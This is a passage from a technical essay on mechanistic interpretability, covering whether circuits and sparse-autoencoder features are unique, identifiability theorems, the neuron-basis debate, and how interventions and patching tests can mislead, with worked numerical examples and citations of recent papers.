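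To see whether the differences matter, Makou and colleagues started with the connections shared by the circuits for all five conditions, then added those found in only one band's circuit. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the other bands. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the band the connections came from, so connections that seem specific to rare words help almost as much with common ones.

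A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The added connections again helped the other bands nearly as much as their own. Only one of the five models showed a reliable advantage for the home band (1.9 percentage points).

These results would mean little unless the method can detect a real difference, so Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two known routes. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the right answer was a word to copy from the prompt or an entry in a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. In those models, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

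Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for structural differences between circuits that don't affect the circuits' behaviour. In their view, a search returns one circuit from a family of interchangeable ones, and small changes in the input affect which one it returns.

There is good evidence that the circuits are not specialised for rare or common words, but weaker evidence that they share a single mechanism. Two circuits could copy every kind of word correctly using different methods, just as the two adding algorithms described earlier get every sum right in different ways.

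In a more direct test, Makou and colleagues took the model's internal state while it processed words from one band and inserted it into a run on words from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94 per cent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the bands matched. But these figures come from the layer where the test worked best, which in most of the models is near the end of the network. By then the state may already contain the finished answer. The test therefore shows that the model stores the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but the steps leading to it could still differ.

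The best evidence for a single mechanism comes from the attention heads that the circuits share. Earlier research found that models copy sequences using two kinds of head together. One kind attends to the previous word, and the other, called an induction head, finds the earlier occurrence of a pattern and copies what came next. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction heads belong to the core shared by all five conditions.

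Makou and colleagues have direct evidence that repeated searches give different circuits, even with the same settings, and that different subsets of connections can do the same job. They do not fully explain these results, and they leave open whether the model also contains several independent pathways.

To decide whether two circuits are one mechanism, researchers would need an agreed test of when two explanations describe the same computation. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) study the closely related problem of how to tell whether two different models share an interpretation. One obstacle they identify is that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

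### Do all the circuits share a common part?

In the trend-plus-noise example, the part common to all admissible trends is the smoothest trend, which is itself admissible. Circuits for the same task also share connections, but these may not work by themselves. The 11 connections common to the GPT-2 circuits do most of the naming task. In the copying task, the connections that appear in all five conditions retain 71 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest Pythia model but only 14 per cent in the largest. Adding the connections that appear in three or four conditions restores nearly all the lost accuracy in the four larger models, but the result then includes connections found in most of the circuits rather than all of them.

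The strict common part probably fails because some connections can substitute for others. Suppose one step of the computation can go through either of two connections, and some circuits include only the first while the rest include only the second. Every circuit carries out the step, but the common part leaves it out because neither connection is in every circuit. The trends don't have this problem because they differ only in the amount of noise.

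The circuits overlap more in their components than in their connections. In the largest Pythia model, the shared connections alone give an accuracy of about 12 per cent. Keeping every outgoing connection of the components where those shared connections start raises accuracy by 85 percentage points, to about 97 per cent. Makou and colleagues regard the higher figure as inflated, because the circuit then includes connections that the search did not select. Still, it suggests that the shared components are nearly sufficient for the task, even if the searches connect them differently.

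We also know less about how much all the circuits have in common than we do about the splits of a series, because the formulas for the series cover every admissible split. Chen and colleagues have 20 circuits out of an unknown number, and another could only shorten the list of 11 shared connections or leave it unchanged.

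## Are the features that circuits are built from unique?

The circuits in the previous section consist of attention heads, perceptrons, neurons and the connections between them, all of which come from the network's design. Many researchers build circuits from features instead, because a single component may do several unrelated jobs. Such a circuit can be unique only for a given list of features. If a different list describes the model's activity equally well, the same search will return a different circuit.

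### One vector, many bases

Suppose a layer's activity consists of just two numbers, and on some prompt they are 3 and 1. We can write this vector as a sum of two directions in more than one way:

(3, 1) = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

(3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)

A basis is a set of directions such that we can write every vector as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. In the plane, any two directions that do not lie on the same line form a basis, so there are infinitely many bases. Each gives a different description of the features in the prompt.

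A single vector gives us no reason to prefer one basis, but a collection of vectors may. If the activity on four other prompts is (2, 2), (5, 5), (1, −1) and (4, −4), the diagonal basis describes each vector with one active feature, while the other basis needs two. Sparse coding chooses directions so that few are active at a time, on the assumption that any given text involves only a few of the concepts a model represents.

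Many researchers believe that a model represents far more concepts than there are numbers in its residual stream, so they look for more directions than a basis contains. In that case, even a fixed dictionary of directions leaves a choice. If the dictionary consists of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then

(3, 1) = (3 − c) × (1, 0) + (1 − c) × (0, 1) + c × (1, 1)

for every value of c. If activations can't be negative, c can be anything from 0 to 1. As with the noise variance in the trend-plus-noise example, we can move along this range without changing the total.

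### How a sparse autoencoder chooses

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder computes an activation for each feature by taking a weighted sum of the model's activity and setting negative results to zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts both halves to minimise a loss, which in the classic version is

squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature activations

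The number λ determines how much accuracy the researcher will give up for sparsity. Every direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving the activations and doubling the lengths of the directions.

In the example, (1, 1) has length 1.41. Shrinking it to length 1 turns an activation of c into 1.41c, so the three activations add up to 4 − 0.59c. This sum, and therefore the penalty, is smallest when c = 1, which gives 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1). A penalty on the number of active features would be the same for c = 0 and c = 1, since both use two. Many newer autoencoders, known as TopK, have no penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each input.

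The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for the same layer of GPT-2 small. Finally, training starts from random weights and can end with many different sets of weights, so the features may depend on the random seed.

### Same data, different seeds

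Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on a perceptron in Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired the features of one with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. A cosine similarity of 0.7 means an angle of about 45 degrees, which is far closer than two random directions in hundreds of dimensions would be.

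Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 features in the larger model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were. Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

These figures depend heavily on the set-up. The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries or let more features be active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was also higher with the classic penalty than with TopK. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries trained with the classic penalty found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared.

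Some of the unmatched features look meaningful. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other run had no similar feature. Its automatically written description predicts quite well where it is active. But a good description is weak evidence that the model uses a feature, since researchers have obtained plausible descriptions even for features of autoencoders trained on models with random weights.

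Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between runs. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a counterpart in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The higher average may be partly due to the smaller dictionary and a looser test, which compared only decoder directions.

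The stable features also matter more. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features from the reconstruction, removing four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Deleting the stable ones still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable features more often respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words.

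The unstable features of different runs may also have something in common. In the two-number example, one run might choose the axes and another the diagonals, but both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs occupy similar subspaces, even though the individual directions differ. This is a fairly loose constraint, because by their measure the unstable features span about 60 per cent as many dimensions as the layer's whole activity.

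A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct accurately without learning reproducible features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on smaller amounts of data with ones trained on 500 million tokens. With only 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the 500-million-token level. But in one set of tests on the model Gemma-2-2B, just 2 per cent of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a strict match among those learned from 500 million. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

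### Splitting, combining and absorption

A larger dictionary may divide a feature into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that a larger dictionary split into three. One was active on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ordinary text.

A larger dictionary can include information that a smaller one misses, as well as splitting the smaller one's features, so we can't treat the two as showing the same information at different levels of detail. Leask and colleagues copied features one at a time from a dictionary of 1,536 features into one of 768. Features similar to one already in the smaller dictionary tended to make its reconstruction worse, because they added the same information twice. The 657 features without a close counterpart, including one for the phrase "make sure", tended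 to improve the reconstruction by adding information the smaller dictionary lacked.

Larger dictionaries also combine features. For example, a network might represent pictures of a single shape, which can be a circle, square or triangle and red, green or blue. A dictionary of six features describes a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a separate feature for each combination, so only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature dictionary, though most people would regard the six features as more basic.

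Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It rewrote each direction using about four of 2,304 more general directions. The feature for Albert Einstein became a sum of features for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. This shows that many features have interpretable components, but the components explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. Also, being able to write a direction as a sum does not mean that the model assembles it that way.

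In feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs where the general one would otherwise be active. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" by a direction p and the word "lion" by a perpendicular direction q, so that its activity on "lion" is p + q. A dictionary containing p and q needs two active features for this word, with activations that add up to 2. A dictionary containing p and the combined direction p + q needs only one, with an activation of 1.41. Every other word starting with L still uses p, so reconstruction is perfect and the description is sparser. But the feature that appears to mean "starts with L" no longer activates on "lion", so a researcher tracing how the model spells would have to know to include the lion feature.

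Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found this pattern in an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one list of numbers. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature responded to nearly all inputs starting with "a". In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding feature responded to only 24 per cent of inputs starting with "ab". A separate "ab" feature had appeared, and its direction included some of the "a" direction. In much larger dictionaries, the "a" feature recovered. The dip also disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could have as many active features as the largest ones, so excessive sparsity was probably the main cause.

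### When sparsity gives a unique answer

If we already know the dictionary, a vector has at most one description with K or fewer active features, provided that every set of 2K dictionary directions is linearly independent. Suppose two such descriptions give the same vector. Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most 2K directions that equals zero. Since those directions are linearly independent, every coefficient in the combination must be zero, so the two descriptions are identical.

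In the plane, this works for K = 1 because no two of the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) lie on the same line. It fails for K = 2 because (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (1, 1) = 0, which is why (3, 1) had two descriptions with two features each.

Peng and colleagues prove a stronger theorem, for the case where the dictionary is unknown. They assume that a model's activity is always an exact sum of at most K features from a dictionary of M, and that any combination of up to 2K directions stays well away from cancelling. They also assume that every set of K features occurs together, in richly varying strengths. Then no other dictionary of size M does the job with K active features, and no dictionary of any size does it with fewer. A smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many features on some input. (The theorem compares only dictionaries that meet the same condition on cancelling.)

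The theorem is consistent with the coloured-shapes example, where nine features gave a sparser description than six, because it does not apply when each colour and shape is either present or absent. If "blue" and "square" could each vary in strength independently, a single "blue square" direction could no longer capture every mixture.

But the assumption about combinations is very hard to satisfy. With 16,384 features, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ ways to choose 64, so no collection of text could contain them all. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) relies only on the combinations that actually occur, but these must be varied enough. For example, no two features may always appear together. If the directions in those combinations are also nearly perpendicular and the reconstruction error is small, two trained autoencoders must have nearly the same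 features and activations.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary is not enough by itself. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different features. They therefore measured how much the active features overlapped between runs, as a share of those active in either. They tested a standard TopK autoencoder and three cumulative changes, using artificial data from a known dictionary and real activity from Pythia-160M:

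| Autoencoder | Overlap on artificial data | Overlap on Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11% | 40% |
| Activations may be negative | 49% | 63% |
| Also a penalty that pushes directions apart | 49% | 53% |
| Also an encoder that works in several steps | 99.7% | 38% |

The full set of changes gives an almost unique answer when the data are sparse sums of features, but does slightly worse than the standard method on Pythia. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training, since this version had the lowest reconstruction error. Another possibility is that Pythia's activity isn't a sparse sum of features.

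Other theorems have similar conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that features can be fully and uniquely recovered in the limit of extreme sparsity, where at most one feature is active at a time. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows the number of features to be unknown, but also limits how many can be active in each data point. Ghosh and colleagues prove that autoencoders trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features, but they assume, among other things, that all the best solutions share the same features. Their proof does not establish whether a real language model meets that condition.

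Language models clearly do not meet some of the assumptions. Reconstruction is never exact. In tests by Leask and colleagues, making the dictionary 128 times larger only reduced the error from 2.72 to 1.14. Some concepts also appear to need more than one direction. For instance, GPT-2 arranges the days of the week roughly in a circle, which has no natural pair of axes.

The theory may still hold approximately for common features. Peng and colleagues show that, if their assumptions hold and the data are varied enough, even a dictionary that is too small should recover the most common features, which should then persist in larger dictionaries. In two embedding models, about 70 per cent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 directions had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions.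 These results fit the finding that larger dictionaries overlap less, since they contain more rare features. They are evidence of a stable core, but other theories could also predict one, and the tests did not cover models that generate text.

Even in this theory, the directions are not always unique. When one feature is active only if a more general one is too, as with "lion" and "starts with L", we can subtract some of the general direction from the specific one and increase the general feature's activation to compensate. Each feature is still active on the same inputs as before. But a developer who steers the model by adding the "lion" direction will get different results depending on which version the autoencoder found.

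### Independent components

Independent component analysis instead chooses directions so that the components' values are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the others. For a plain linear mixture with at least as many measurements as components, the components are unique apart from their order, sign and scale, provided that at most one is normally distributed.

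The restriction on normal distributions is necessary because two independent normal variables with equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so the original axes can't be recovered from the data. The economic models discussed earlier usually assume normal shocks, so this method can't be used to choose among their splits.

Sparsity and independence can also lead to different bases. Suppose a layer's activity is equally likely to be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) or (−1, −1). The two numbers are independent, so independent component analysis gives the original axes. But each point needs only one active feature in the diagonal basis, instead of two, so sparse coding gives the diagonals if the autoencoder allows negative activations. Each rule gives one answer, but the data don't determine which rule to use.

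Language models fit the assumptions of independent component analysis poorly, because concepts such as Paris and France often occur together and there are probably more features than measurements.

### Making dictionaries agree

Several groups have tried to make autoencoders more consistent. Some tie the features' directions closely to the data, some put the features in a fixed order of importance, and others train on text the model has generated. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as an ordinary dictionary.

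Researchers could get consistent features just by agreeing to use the same random seed. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders, used one seed throughout. Paulo and Belrose learned this from the developers and concluded that another group's success in matching features between neighbouring layers probably depended on the shared seed. Pooling many runs is better than fixing a seed because it favours features that don't depend on the starting point. But every run may share the same bias, such as a preference for a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features.

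Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task. Interest in a complete list of parts has also declined. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to decompose models fully, now prioritises work with more immediate uses in safety. Lindsey's reasons are mainly practical, such as the need to investigate misconduct by AI systems.

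### Back to neurons

Late in 2026, several researchers argued for using individual neurons as the units. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes neurons from other possible units. Suppose the weighted sums for two neurons are 3 and −1. A nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero gives (3, 0). In the diagonal basis, the same sums are 1 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1). Both coefficients are positive, so applying the nonlinearity in this basis would leave the vector at (3, −1) and change what the network computes.

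The output of a perceptron also splits naturally into one term per neuron. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Like the sum over layers, this split does not depend on a random seed.

Researchers argued against treating neurons as features because some neurons respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023), for example, cited a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A popular explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping sets of neurons.

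In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence and that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves, and estimates that about 90 per cent of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. Cammarata stresses that these figures depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

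In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both when it refers to the writer of the fourth Gospel and when it refers to a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. This neuron has one function if we name it by its output, but two if we name it by the texts that activate it. Both descriptions use the same basis, so fixing the basis does not determine how to name the parts.

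Fixing the basis doesn't necessarily give short explanations either. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) report that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026) removed the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one model's specialised subnetworks and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. But the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 models and found that the number of neurons needed grows with model size. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 38 to 22 per cent as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

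Neurons also cover only part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream even if they don't overlap in the neurons. In an attention head, we can rotate the values that the head moves between positions and undo the rotation in the weights that write its output, without changing the model's behaviour. The architecture therefore doesn't fix a basis for those values.

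Researchers who use neurons still have to decide which ones make up a mechanism. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Méloux and colleagues found many perfect circuits in the XOR network they searched, even though its units were individual neurons.

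## Can interventions show which split is right?

All the circuits described so far reproduce a behaviour, so we cannot choose between them by checking their outputs. Statisticians cannot choose between the trends in the θ = 0.5 example either, because they have only the series. But an interpretability researcher can also change a network's internal activity, and two circuits with identical outputs may respond differently to the change.

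### Filtering the circuits of a tiny network

*Which Circuit is it?*, a 2026 series of blog posts, tests how much interventions help. It uses a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained to compute XOR. The series lists every possible subcircuit and numbers them by the neurons they keep. Subcircuits with the same number can keep different connections.

The researchers first looked only at outputs, and found that several choices of neurons gave the right answer on all four inputs. They then added noise to the inputs and tried values far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1), but the results for circuits 34 and 44 were still too close to separate them. In a second network, trained without noise, one circuit performed better on noisy inputs and another on distant inputs, so the tests gave conflicting results.

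Next, they changed single neurons. If a circuit is a good explanation, changing a neuron inside it should affect the circuit's output and the full network's output in the same way. Circuit 34 did slightly better than circuit 44 on this test. Changing a neuron outside the circuit should make little difference to the network. This held for ordinary values, but every circuit, including 34, failed with extreme values.

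The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats the whole circuit as one block and mixes two runs of the network, one on the original input and one on another input:

| Test | What the researchers overwrite | What should happen | Best circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The circuit, with its original activity, during the other run | The original output returns | Several, all perfect |
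| Necessity | The circuit, with its activity from the other run, during the original run | The original output disappears | Several, all perfect |
| Completeness | Everything else, with its original activity, during the other run | The original output does not return | 34 alone |
| Independence | Everything else, with its activity from the other run, during the original run | The original output remains | 34 alone |

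Only the tests that interfered with the rest of the network distinguished between the candidate circuits. Many published circuits are supported mainly by evidence of sufficiency, which did not distinguish between the candidates here.

Even so, the tests select only a set of neurons. Circuit 34 has several variants that contain the same neurons but connect them differently. Some of these variants are not contained in one another, but all of them scored the same because the tests overwrite neurons rather than individual connections. Researchers can also patch single connections, which might distinguish the variants.

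### Every subset of twelve neurons

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but it is possible to test every subset of one group of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) did this in response to a demonstration in Cammarata's essay on neurons, which the company Goodfire published. The model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. A diagram of the contributions to this answer pointed to a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons. With these neurons removed, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. With 18 random neurons from the same layers removed instead, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

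The experiment shows that the group matters, but not whether the model needs all 18 neurons or whether a different group would have had the same effect. Yavuz studied these questions in smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons. Such a group has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capitals for a country. Yavuz measured the margin, the score of the right option minus the score of the wrong one. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. The 12 neurons' separate effects added up to almost exactly their combined effect, and the same group had a similar effect on new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons look like a mechanism for recalling capitals.

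But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The neurons have nearly the same values on every question, with a typical activation of about 2.5 that typically varies by only 0.12. The model evidently relies on this steady signal, but a signal that is the same for France and Sweden cannot determine which capital the model chooses. Zeroing had shown that the neurons were necessary for a normal margin, but that result alone could easily have led to naming them after a job they don't do.

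The second study used questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied the activity of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, here "Simba", in most cases, whereas patching random neurons never did:

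| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where the full group flips the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips the *Lion King* answer | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no shared neurons each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cut-off after looking at some of the data, but simple arithmetic suggests a reason for the pattern. Suppose the margin is 3 and each of the 12 neurons lowers it by 0.8. Any four neurons can then flip the answer, so the group can be divided into three separate sets that each flip it. If the margin is 6 and each neuron still lowers it by 0.8, flipping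 the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four.

Adding up the effects of single neurons predicts the effect of a subset fairly well, although the measured effect is about a fifth smaller than the sum. Separate subsets that flip an answer may therefore be parts of one pool of contributions rather than rival mechanisms. If so, it makes more sense to report how much each neuron contributes than to ask which set of neurons is "the" mechanism.

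The group's role is still uncertain. Yavuz found that patching in activity from an unrelated two-step question also typically removed 85 to 92 per cent of the margin, so much of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba". The subsets also come from 12 preselected neurons, so a model could contain many alternatives outside the group.

### When any algorithm fits

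Neuron patching tests which parts of a model affect its behaviour. Researchers can test what those parts compute with interchange interventions, which swap a supposed intermediate value between two runs, as in the earlier example of the network that adds three numbers.

A network may spread such a value over many neurons, so researchers often translate a layer's activity into new coordinates, swap one or more of them, and translate the result back. A popular method, distributed alignment search, uses a rotation for the translation and trains it to make the swaps give the outputs the algorithm predicts. Researchers then treat a high score on new examples as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

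The evidence from interventions depends on which translations we allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if we allow any reversible translation, then under certain conditions every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activity in each layer, and that some activity in each layer can produce each output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and the inputs must be ones we could list one by one, as we can with text.

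Roughly, the proof works because a layer's activity identifies the input, so a flexible enough translation can act as a lookup table. A swap creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces, and the translation can map it to whatever activity gives the output the algorithm requires.

The theorem shows only that such a translation exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used the naming task (Anna, Tom and the bag) and an algorithm with one intermediate value, which records the order of the names. With a flexible translation, Pythia models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100 per cent of swaps. An untrained model cannot do the task, so the algorithm must have come from the translation.

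Restricting the translation to rotations restores much of the test's value. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the rotation's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the most flexible translation scored nearly perfectly from the start. Testing on names absent from the training examples also helps. The learned translation scored poorly on these names, which showed that it was partly a memorised table.

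The restriction to rotations is an assumption about how networks store information, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex a translation may be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some evidence for linear storage, reporting that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Like the assumption that trend and noise are uncorrelated, the restriction narrows the set of answers but does not come from the data.

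*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions doesn't alone show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. To locate the variables, a researcher has to assign them to separate blocks of the network.

### Can a patch create the mechanism it finds?

Even a linear search may find a mechanism that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that simply copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden neurons hold x, 0 and x, and the output is

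0 × first neuron + 2 × second neuron + 1 × third neuron = x

Only the third neuron carries the signal. The first is disconnected, meaning that its value has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were not always 0.

Suppose we run the network on the input 1 and patch in activity from a run on the input 5. Overwriting the third neuron changes the output to 5, as expected. Patching along the diagonal direction that gives the first two neurons equal weight also changes the output to 5, because the hidden values go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The disconnected neuron's value differs by 4 between the two runs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant neuron. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, since the output changes as if we had found the signal, although the signal normally travels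 through the third neuron.

Real perceptrons offer plenty of opportunities for this. In GPT-2 small, each perceptron has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that encodes the order of the names in the naming task, once in a perceptron and once in the residual stream. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction:

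| What they patched | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole perceptron | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the perceptron | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the wrong name is ahead on average. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect, while the one in the perceptron loses most of it. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual-stream direction a genuine representation. Patching the whole perceptron even helped the right name slightly, so the perceptron does not seem to pass on this signal in normal operation.

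In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the label "illusion". They argue that a healthy network's activity usually varies partly along disconnected dimensions, because nothing prevents it, so a faithful direction can have a large disconnected part.

Their example is the third neuron of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. If the second neuron falls by 1 and the third rises by 2, the output stays the same, so this combination is disconnected. Removing the combination from the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the true signal would count as an illusion.

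This figure depends on leaving the remainder shorter than the original direction, as Wu and colleagues do. Makelov and colleagues' test patches along the line that the remainder spans, which means stretching it back to length 1, and the output is then the full 5. Wu and colleagues say that this stretching would make the apparent illusion larger, but by the arithmetic it becomes smaller. Their wider criticism still holds, because removing the disconnected part of the "illusory" diagonal leaves a remainder on the same line, which also gives 5. Both directions therefore pass the test in this network, so it cannot distinguish them.

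Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the copying network. If we rotate the coordinates of its hidden layer, the diagonal takes over the role of the third neuron. The network has no nonlinearity that would distinguish one set of coordinates from another, and Wu and colleagues consider both descriptions of its computation right. Makelov and colleagues reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix a perceptron's activity with the residual stream, which are separate components.

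The two sides also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues consider the search a failure because the direction it found flips only 4.2 per cent of answers, given that the model gets 91.6 per cent of the sentences right. They add that the right name's lead can halve without changing the answer, for example if its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three directions of this strength would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may have learned only how to produce one particular answer.

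On the naming task, the comparison with the whole perceptron is the strongest evidence because it does not depend on how we define an illusion. If patching a direction inside a component has a strong effect but patching the entire component does not, that effect is poor evidence that the component normally carries the signal. The direction may still be useful for controlling the model.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that the problem extends beyond disconnected dimensions. A search can join any direction that separates the inputs to any direction that steers the output, even if the model uses both for other purposes. They searched Pythia-1B for a rule that no English speaker follows: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the man is", "the woman are"). Using translations only slightly more flexible than rotations, they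 found a "feature" that made the verb depend on gender in this way.

Other features are more plausible, such as the carry in addition. A person who adds 27 and 64 carries a 1 to the tens column, and a published benchmark had suggested that language models might do so too. Rotations had failed to find the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. The more flexible translations found a direction that seemed to control it, and a swap along that direction could change the answer from 91 to 81. Yet when Sutter and colleagues deleted the plane containing this direction, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting random planes left it at 99.1 per cent on average. The model apparently doesn't need the plane to add, but the researchers don't call this proof, because a model can sometimes make up for a removed part.

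### Backups

Researchers call this ability self-repair, and the backup heads in GPT-2 are an example. McGrath and colleagues (2023, cited in Yavuz) described a similar "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for the loss of an earlier one. An ablation can therefore make an important component look useless.

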